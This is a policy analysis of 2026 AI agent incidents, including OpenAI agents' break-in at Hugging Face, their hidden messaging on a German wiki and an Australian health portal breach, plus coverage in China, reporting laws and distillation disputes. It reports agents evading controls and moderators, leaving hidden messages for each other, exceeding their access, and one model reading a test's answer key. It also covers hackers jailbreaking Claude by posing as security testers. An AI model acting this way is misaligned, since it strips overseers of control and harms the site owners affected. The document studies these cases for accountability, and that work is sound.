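So many admissions in three weeks made some observers suspect that they were partly advertising. Xinhua, China's state news agency, devoted a section of *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) to this idea. It quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, who thought that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model "conveniently serves as an ad for it". It also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Claude Mythos.

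Advertising may explain part of OpenAI's July 21 statement, which mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its hacking-capable models. But it is a poor explanation for the rest of what OpenAI published. A company that only wanted to impress customers would not reveal that its staff had found the message board on June 27 and let the test continue. Anthropic also had no obvious commercial reason to tell two organizations about break-ins they had missed.

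### What GLM-5.2 did and did not do

In China, the best-known part of the story was about Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. The evidence suggests that Hugging Face used it mainly to investigate the attack afterwards, although many headlines credited the model with stopping it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the notice of July 16, described two uses of AI. A monitoring system that used a language model, which Hugging Face did not name, helped detect the intrusion. Staff then tried to use leading commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

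American coverage soon merged the two uses. On July 20 Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model to detect the attack as well as to understand it. Three days later Reuters wrote that the company had used a Chinese model to "rein in" a rogue agent. Hugging Face encouraged this version when Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had contained the attack very quickly with GLM-5.2.

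After reading the reports of August 26, Patel concluded that no evidence showed significant real-time defense by open models. Many of the agents had stopped early on July 12 because their test runs ended at OpenAI, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, replied to Patel that open models had helped staff close some back doors that surviving agents were still using. Patel added this to his article but stood by his conclusion. Delangue's claim is plausible, but it would mean that open models helped with the clean-up, not that GLM-5.2 beat the attackers.

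The refusals by American models were a real problem. METR's investigators ran into the same kind of filter when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, and OpenAI had to switch it off for them. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face because the company could run it itself, without a provider's filters. Any sufficiently capable open-weight model, from any country, would have had that advantage. Hugging Face also said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

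### How China covered the break-in

The Chinese technology press got the order of events right. On July 23, TechNode (2026), which covers Chinese technology in English, reported that GLM-5.2 was used after the breach to analyze the logs. It called this use of the model the most dramatic part of the story.

The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, published its version the same day. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) had a headline that went further than its text, which mostly described GLM-5.2 as helping to analyze data. The article also used the case to criticize American policy. One expert, Chen Jing, told the newspaper that the incident exposed "structural flaws" in the closed American approach, since filters meant to stop attackers had shut out defenders. The article contrasted this with news that Washington was considering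 a ban on Chinese models. It added that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, but that figure came from a report published in the spring, so it could not reflect any effect of the break-in.

Yet the same article ended with Liu Dian of Fudan University saying that cooperation between China and the United States was "far more necessary than confrontation". Liu suggested that the two countries work together to monitor risks and respond to security incidents.

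State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face seeking Chinese help, according to ChinaTalk, an American newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. Another Xinhua article claimed that Z.ai's model had "saved the day". ChinaTalk argues that Beijing did not necessarily order this coverage, because Chinese outlets know that patriotic stories attract readers. American outlets had made the same mistake about GLM-5.2 in their headlines without any such motive.

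Xinhua's longer analysis of August 9 was more careful than its title. Its reporters wrote from London and relied heavily on British academics and the UK institute. They reported that the public disclosures gave no sign of massive data theft or lasting damage, and quoted an Oxford researcher who blamed the deliberate removal of safeguards and rejected the idea of an AI "going rogue on its own". They recommended stronger regulation and mentioned steps by China, the European Union and the United States. However, they wrote only about American developers and did not mention Kimi K3's escape from Frontier's sandbox, which had been reported a few days earlier. A Chinese reader could have concluded that only American models got out of their test environments.

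Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, published the most neutral report. On August 29, three days after OpenAI and the outside investigators issued their reports with Chinese translations, it summarized the findings in technical language. It asked how developers could detect such behavior in time and stop agents from increasing the danger by working together. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state-directed newspaper gave such prominence to an incident that had little to do with China. It took the article's lack of policy proposals as a sign that AI-related hacking was not yet urgent for China's leaders.

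Chinese security specialists drew practical lessons from the incident. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, told Science and Technology Daily that defenders would need AI systems that detect and isolate an attacker at machine speed. He also advised organizations to treat every agent as a potential insider threat and restrict what it can do. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, wrote that a human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and still get in. He recommended firm limits on running time, computing power and network access.

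Zhou also asked for more rigorous disclosure that clearly separated confirmed facts, speculation and claims that still lacked evidence. He wrote this in July, when OpenAI had published only its preliminary findings. The August reports provided much of what he had asked for, and the translations made them easier for Chinese engineers to use. By then state media were turning to the broader politics of AI safety ahead of the September summit between Xi and Trump.

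### What openness cost abroad

OpenAI's disclosure did the company no measurable harm in China in the weeks that followed. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, so it had few customers there to lose. Chinese coverage ranged from gloating to sober, and several of the harsher articles still called for cooperation. Two months after the disclosure, the United States and China were discussing how to notify each other of AI incidents. The break-in did not prevent these talks, though it may have encouraged them or made no difference.

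The American government arguably suffered a small political setback. Beijing gained a good argument against restrictions on open-weight models, because a Chinese model had helped an American company after American models refused. But Hugging Face disclosed this in its notice of July 16, five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, so OpenAI could not have prevented the setback by staying silent. Americans were also already arguing against a ban. Almost 200 technology companies were urging Washington not to cut off access to Chinese models, according to a Politico report that the Global Times cited.

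From OpenAI's disclosures, Chinese developers also learned that the company had an unreleased model able to find unknown flaws and coordinate hundreds of agents, and that training for persistence and teamwork had probably contributed. In the race models, such news can make a follower either give up or gamble, but the Chinese coverage shows no sign of either. OpenAI withheld some quantitative details and most of the agents' verbatim reasoning, which shows that a company can explain a failure at length and still protect what it considers commercially valuable.

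The failure itself caused OpenAI's largest visible setbacks. The company delayed training runs for its most advanced models, locked away the research model and accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls. It would have needed to do much of this even if it had not disclosed the failure.

The case was easy in some respects. The victim was an American company, so no foreign government had to explain to its citizens why an American system had entered its network. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Delangue publicly praised OpenAI's cooperation in the investigation. Regulators in other countries can still act on an admission months later, so a quiet July and August do not show what the final consequences will be.

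Schneier, a security expert, thought there would have been an international crisis if the agents had run on a Chinese company's model. He also wondered why the US authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under the federal law against computer break-ins. The reaction in Washington to Kimi K3, which had only read an answer key, somewhat supports his first point. A Chinese developer that admitted to breaking into an American company could reasonably expect worse, so the mild reaction to OpenAI's disclosure gives Chinese companies little reason to make similar disclosures.

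## The German wiki: a failure not announced, and the laws on reporting

OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face break-in on August 26, 2026. Nine days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German programmers' website that spring, and that the company had known for weeks without announcing it. The two failures happened at the same company within a few months, so they allow a rough comparison between an announced failure and an unannounced one.

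### What happened on DseWiki

DseWiki is a site for software developers that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI was running agents on a timed test of web research. These agents had permission to go online, so they did not have to escape from a sandbox as the Hugging Face attackers had (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's controls should have kept them from changing other people's sites, but the agents found ways to write on old wikis and left each other answers there.

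*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the main dates. Agents began posting on DseWiki on May 24, and a human moderator noticed and cleaned up on June 2. Activity rose sharply on June 16, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. When agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages, they warned each other and made backup copies. The posts stopped on June 22, except for a few on July 1 and 2, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down.

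Some messages contained advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the messages in late August. They had started searching the open web for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3 what kinds of site an agent might be able to write on, and its suggestions included early wikis. A Chinese open-weight model therefore helped expose an American failure, though this got much less attention than GLM-5.2's part in the Hugging Face story. The agents were easy to link to OpenAI because about half their usernames seemed to refer to the company.

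Published counts of the activity differ, though they probably describe the same events. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE roughly 17,000 posts, and The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) about 18,000 messages. Reuters worked from an advance copy of the researchers' report and gave only a minimum. Edits and posts are also different units, since one edit can add several messages, and a moderator's deletion counts as an edit but adds no messages. The total may also depend on how the researchers treated backup copies, because they had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

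Within days Reuters reported at least ten affected sites besides DseWiki, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers found many of these sites. A hobby site's owner who finds strange messages on it is unlikely to work out that they come from a test in California.

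### What OpenAI knew, and why it kept quiet

Reuters' first report, which La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán* carried at length, relied partly on anonymous sources. Two people told the agency that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it secret while executives dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Four people said that legal advisers and others had resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation.

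OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation. The company also said that it couldn't respond properly to a report it had not seen, and that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. Willison noted that the first denial was narrow. It did not address whether executives had decided to keep the wiki case quiet.

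Some employees may have known much earlier. According to The Indian Express (2026), the researchers found that computers with addresses associated with OpenAI had visited the wiki in June, and that the agents' posts fell sharply after that month. The June visits cast doubt on Stanciuc's statement, in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026), that nothing in OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the edits. Engineers may have stopped the agents in June and treated the matter as closed, and senior staff may have heard about it only in August.

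OpenAI had also not disclosed the case when asked directly about such incidents. On August 10 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked how often its models had reached the internet without authorization during training or testing. OpenAI replied on August 31. In a letter of September 2, two days before the Reuters story, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but had neither described nor counted them. The footnote may have referred only to the Hugging Face agents, which had also been active in May, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI was avoiding mention of the wiki. But a full answer would probably have revealed the wiki case.

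On September 5, OpenAI confirmed the incident in a post on X. It said it had considered the wiki case an instance of misalignment, similar to examples in its earlier safety reports, but had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident. It conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such cases and promised to publish some within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say in the post when it had learned of the wiki activity.

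OpenAI's distinction has some merit. Hugging Face had lost private code and needed to know who had taken it, whereas the agents had stolen nothing from DseWiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepted the difference as real. But a company that classifies an incident as research can wait until it has something interesting to publish before telling the people affected. On DseWiki, those people included a volunteer who had been deleting the agents' messages by hand.

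OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to avoid more bad news. It was already under pressure over Hugging Face, and it launched its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. None of the published accounts suggests that it kept quiet because of China. Willison found any deliberate cover-up hard to understand, since the evidence was on public websites.

The silence weakened OpenAI's position in Washington. In a September 9 letter, Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the company had learned that its agents were using other sites and why it had not disclosed this. He also used the affair to argue for mandatory independent audits. Congressman Pat Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November.

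### The disclosure standards

The promised standards appeared on September 16, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out the timetable:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
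| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation | None |

The last category is for complex cases, particularly those involving outsiders. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have belonged there. The wiki case probably would have too. The framework therefore sets no deadline for the cases that people outside the company most need to know about.

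The new rules are still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. It can now publish a case before it has fixed the cause. Two of the first six reports described smaller cases similar to the wiki one, in which agents had used a software repository as a message board and a public file-hosting site to pass files to each other.

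The rules remain voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had already told Fortune that the lasting solution was to expand the law. OpenAI said it was working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### The Ministry of State Security's article

On September 17 China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on WeChat about the wiki. The state newspaper Global Times summarized it in English. The ministry described how the agents had recognized each other by name, shared methods for evading restrictions and helped each other survive the moderators' clean-up. It warned that groups of agents could spread such methods across borders in ways that would be hard to trace.

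The ministry then turned to OpenAI's silence, writing that the companies involved had reportedly spotted the activity within weeks but had neither published the details promptly nor warned the public. It blamed this delay for similar activity that reportedly appeared on another foreign platform within months.

The charge of delay was fair, but the claim about what the delay caused was not well supported. If the ministry meant Hugging Face, the agents there were a separate group, and they had begun exchanging messages inside OpenAI's own systems in May. A public warning in June might have made other websites more alert, but it would not have repaired the sandbox, and OpenAI's staff already had their own warnings about that.

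Chinese state media had treated the Hugging Face case differently. Much of their coverage celebrated a Chinese model's usefulness and criticized the closed American approach, and some called for cooperation. The wiki story offered no Chinese success to celebrate, and the ministry presented it as a security threat that a foreign company had made worse by staying silent. Its tone was stern, but most of its advice was practical. It recommended monitoring agents, limiting their permissions, stopping them when they overstep and keeping the records. In Global Times' summary, the ministry did not ask Chinese developers to publish their own failures.

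Some Chinese coverage of the announced failures was neutral. *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a short item in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their agents' break-ins and now faced European inquiries. It added only that the events had raised concern about a "loss of control" of AI.

A spy agency and a business newspaper would probably write differently about any failure, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure. But OpenAI's silence gave the ministry another accusation, which American senators were already making.

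### The Australian government portal

Six days after the ministry's article, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. When the agent could not get some data from one agency's site, it turned to the Medicare portal, got past the security measures and read files that were not public. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

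Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the affair from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) adds some of the dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| August 11 | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old test and training runs. |
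| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
| September 11 | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox. |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency. |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. |
| September 23 | Albanese announces it in New York, where he is attending the UN General Assembly. |

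The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. Apparently nobody noticed it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for 30 days before it told the agency, and another 13 days passed before the announcement. OpenAI was therefore responsible for the largest avoidable delay, but the email also took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In the released messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

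OpenAI had emailed an address where the public reports security flaws, and had described the event as a "security vulnerability". Outside researchers normally report weaknesses this way, but it is a strange way for a company to tell a government that its own agent has been inside the government's system. OpenAI's six reports of September 16 did not include the Australian case either, although the company had known of it for five weeks. It may have had a good reason, since announcing the weakness before Services Australia had repaired it could have helped other attackers.

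Albanese told Sam Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and threatened legal consequences. His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. This response from an ally was harsher than anything Beijing had directed at OpenAI over Hugging Face, though Australia, unlike China, was the victim. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the authorities were also investigating why their own systems had missed the intrusion.

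### What the laws require

Albanese could complain about OpenAI's delay, but the AI incident laws in California, New York, the European Union and China would not have required the company to tell him. They require reports to the authorities that made the rules, and they differ considerably in what counts as an incident.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers of frontier models. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

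- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

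A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed on largely follows California's definition but sets a shorter deadline.

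No general federal rule requires a developer to report such failures. Nolan confirmed this in September, when OpenAI was still only proposing ways to report to the US government. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, provides for reports within 72 hours of serious cyberattacks, but it places the duty on the operators under attack, not on the company whose agent attacked them.

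Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The law defines a serious incident as a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" (European Commission, 2025) leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

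The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they are following the law, sets exact deadlines. Signatories, including OpenAI, have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Nolan attributed two of these deadlines to Article 55 itself.

China's rules require much faster reporting but mainly concern damage to networks. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on incident reporting, in force since November 2025, apply to organizations that run networks in China or provide services through them. They cover attacks, faults and human errors that harm networks, systems or data, and sort them into four grades. An ordinary company has to report incidents in the top three grades, such as one that exposes the personal data of more than a million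 people. It would not have to report an agent that deceived its testers without damaging anything. Alibaba's ROME agent, which diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, probably did too little damage to reach the threshold.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Do foreign governments learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | No duty to tell them. The state may share reports with the federal government and publishes an anonymous yearly summary from 2027. |
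| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to tell them |
| US federal law | No general duty on developers | Nobody | No |
| EU, AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | EU authorities do. There is no duty to tell countries outside the EU. |
| China, incident measures | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for other operators | Cyberspace authorities, with sector regulators and police in some cases | No duty to tell them |

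The AI Office is a foreign authority to an American company, so European law is the only one of the five under which news of American failures regularly goes abroad, and it goes to allies. China has to rely on newspapers and whatever the companies publish. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic reporting system before they could notify each other of incidents.

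### The wiki case under each law

Suppose OpenAI discovered the wiki activity on June 22, when the first wave of posts stopped. The company has not confirmed a date.

| Law | Does the wiki case count? | Report due if it does |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | July 7 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and probably not | June 25, if the law had applied |
| US federal law | No | None |
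| EU, AI Act and code | Unclear | June 27 as a cybersecurity breach, July 7 as serious harm to property |
| China, incident measures | No | None |

In California only the last type of incident comes close. The agents discussed how to get around OpenAI's controls and avoid detection, and OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke this. But prosecutors would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That would be hard, because the agents were cheating on a web research test with the help of an old wiki. One could argue that large groups of agents working together against their developer's controls do indicate such a risk, but Johnston thought the American transparency laws passed so far did not cover these events. New York's law would probably raise the same difficulty.

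The European answer is less clear, because OpenAI did send the Commission an incident report. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this on September 7 but would not say when the report arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and other accounts of the briefing. If OpenAI sent it in June, it told European regulators without telling the public, whereas a September report may have been prompted only by press coverage. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, so the case fits none of the code's categories well.

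China's measures do not apply to a German website or an American company that offers no service in China. Even if a Chinese developer's agents had filled the same wiki, the developer would probably not have had to report it, because the damage was small and affected someone else's network abroad.

The Australian breach was more serious, but the reporting laws cover it little better. Nobody was hurt, so California's first three categories don't apply. Under the European code it looks more like a reportable cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI would have had five days from August 11 to report it, instead of the 30 it took. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which has no duty under the Act to pass it on to the Australian government.

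### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, in the middle of the summer's disclosures. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information.

OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The inquiries concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's break-ins at three outside organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in October that the office had sent requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name them. One topic was whether companies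 test their models in environments they cannot escape.

The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organizations in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the Commission sent two requests to each company and received the answers on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

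A large obstacle is that the AI Act exempts the research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal and never released. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that legal experts therefore doubted in October that the Commission's powers covered these incidents.

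The Commission has two possible replies. First, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce the risks of *developing* their models, as well as of selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Second, the exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", and the agents did end up in the real world. This argument looks weaker, because the Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and these companies meant to keep their tests inside it.

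The outcome matters beyond these two companies. If the exemption covers internal tests completely, developers will have no European duty to report what their most advanced unreleased models do, even when those models break into other people's computers. If the Commission prevails, a company that discloses such an event may give a foreign regulator the evidence for a fine. The Commission has tried to ease concern about this by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the current inquiries began with incidents that the two companies had themselves announced.

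The inquiries could also cause a dispute between allies. President Trump has made American dominance in AI a central policy aim, and he has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. He could cite a fine for failures in American laboratories as another example.

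## Accusations of copying and spying between the United States and China

The Australian and European complaints about OpenAI concerned agents that had acted without orders, while the accusations between Washington and Beijing have mostly been about what people do with AI models, especially spying and copying. These disputes affect the disclosure of safety failures because they influence who may use a model, how much of its reasoning outsiders can see and what a developer risks by publishing details of its work.

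### Anthropic's espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic admitted in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had got past its safeguards, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company said it had discovered the campaign in mid-September. In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that it made the attribution "with high confidence".

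The hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and broke into a handful of them. They got Claude to help by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defenses. Claude did most of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the hackers had to check its results. Within ten days of discovering the campaign, Anthropic had closed the accounts it identified, warned affected organizations "as appropriate" and contacted the authorities. It told the public about the campaign two months after discovering it.

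Anthropic described the stages of the attack at length but withheld most of what an outsider would need to check the accusation. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company did not name the targets or explain how it had identified the hackers. Anthropic also published no technical traces that other organizations could look for on their own networks. A company has good reason to keep its detection methods secret, since spies would use them to hide better. But Anthropic also made a mistake that invited suspicion. It first claimed that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

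Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said on November 14 that he was not familiar with the details, called the accusation groundless and said that China opposed hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington called it "unfounded speculation" (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). No independent agency had confirmed the attribution at that point. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had noticed the attack, how it knew who was responsible and which organizations the hackers had targeted.

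Other critics doubted that AI had done so much of the work. Some security researchers thought existing agents were not capable of it, and pointed out that only a few of the attacks had succeeded. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, also disputed Anthropic's account.

Anthropic could see what Claude had done because every request passed through its service, but it was less able to tell who employed the people sending them. Its description of the attack therefore deserves more trust than its attribution to the Chinese state, although nobody has published evidence against the attribution.

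### The distillation dispute

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American complaint is that Chinese firms have distilled their competitors' models, breaking the terms of use and using false accounts to hide their identity.

OpenAI and Anthropic both made this charge early in 2026 against firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made the same charge on April 23. In a memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models. The government promised to share information with American developers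 and help them coordinate their defenses. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the problem with other governments, TechRadar reported. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the plan "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry Chinese labs.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model, and senior officials reportedly considered sanctions. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, so Fable's public version could have contributed only to the last weeks of Kimi K3's training. The accusation could still be true, because developers often do this kind of training near the end.

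China's Commerce Ministry replied on July 27. China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the American approach "AI hegemony", said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and warned that China would take "all necessary measures" to protect its interests. The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as the leading American ones, which proves little if distillation takes only weeks. It also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, but in China Daily's account it named none. Developers that release a model's weights often also allow others to train on its outputs, whereas the American companies forbid it. The ministry's objection to sanctions was stronger, since Washington was talking about punishing firms before publishing a detailed case.

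The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the detailed case in an advisory on September 8. They alleged that six Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the firms' development strategy. The table draws on two accounts of the advisory, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

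| Firm | American models | What the agencies alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Organized campaigns since late 2024, partly to train V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Millions of exchanges since mid-2025, including some with Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Distillation in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models at customer service and agent tasks |
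| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Extraction for its M2 model, and a switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT-5 | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Billions of tokens by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning |

The agencies published the names of the firms and models, approximate dates and a long description of methods, such as buying access through resellers that remove the customer's identity. Neither account mentions server logs, account records or sample exchanges that would let an outsider test the claims. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the government directed them, and treated its awareness as an inference.

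The charge is plausible because two competing American companies made it separately and the agencies gave specifics that the accused firms could have tried to refute. None of the six firms responded to The Next Web's request for comment. But the agencies relied partly on disclosures from American companies, which would gain from restrictions on cheaper Chinese rivals. The advisory sets out what the US government believes, but outsiders still have little means of checking it.

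Asked about the advisory on September 9, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports. She hoped the United States would avoid unfounded accusations and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

### How Mythos looked from Beijing

China's main counter-accusation was about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. In May, OpenAI began a limited release of its own hacking-capable model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

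Anthropic considered restricting Mythos a safety measure, but many in China saw it as giving the United States and its allies a powerful tool that China could not have. In June the Global Times reported that the US government had coordinated the project and that it was meant to protect important American and allied software.

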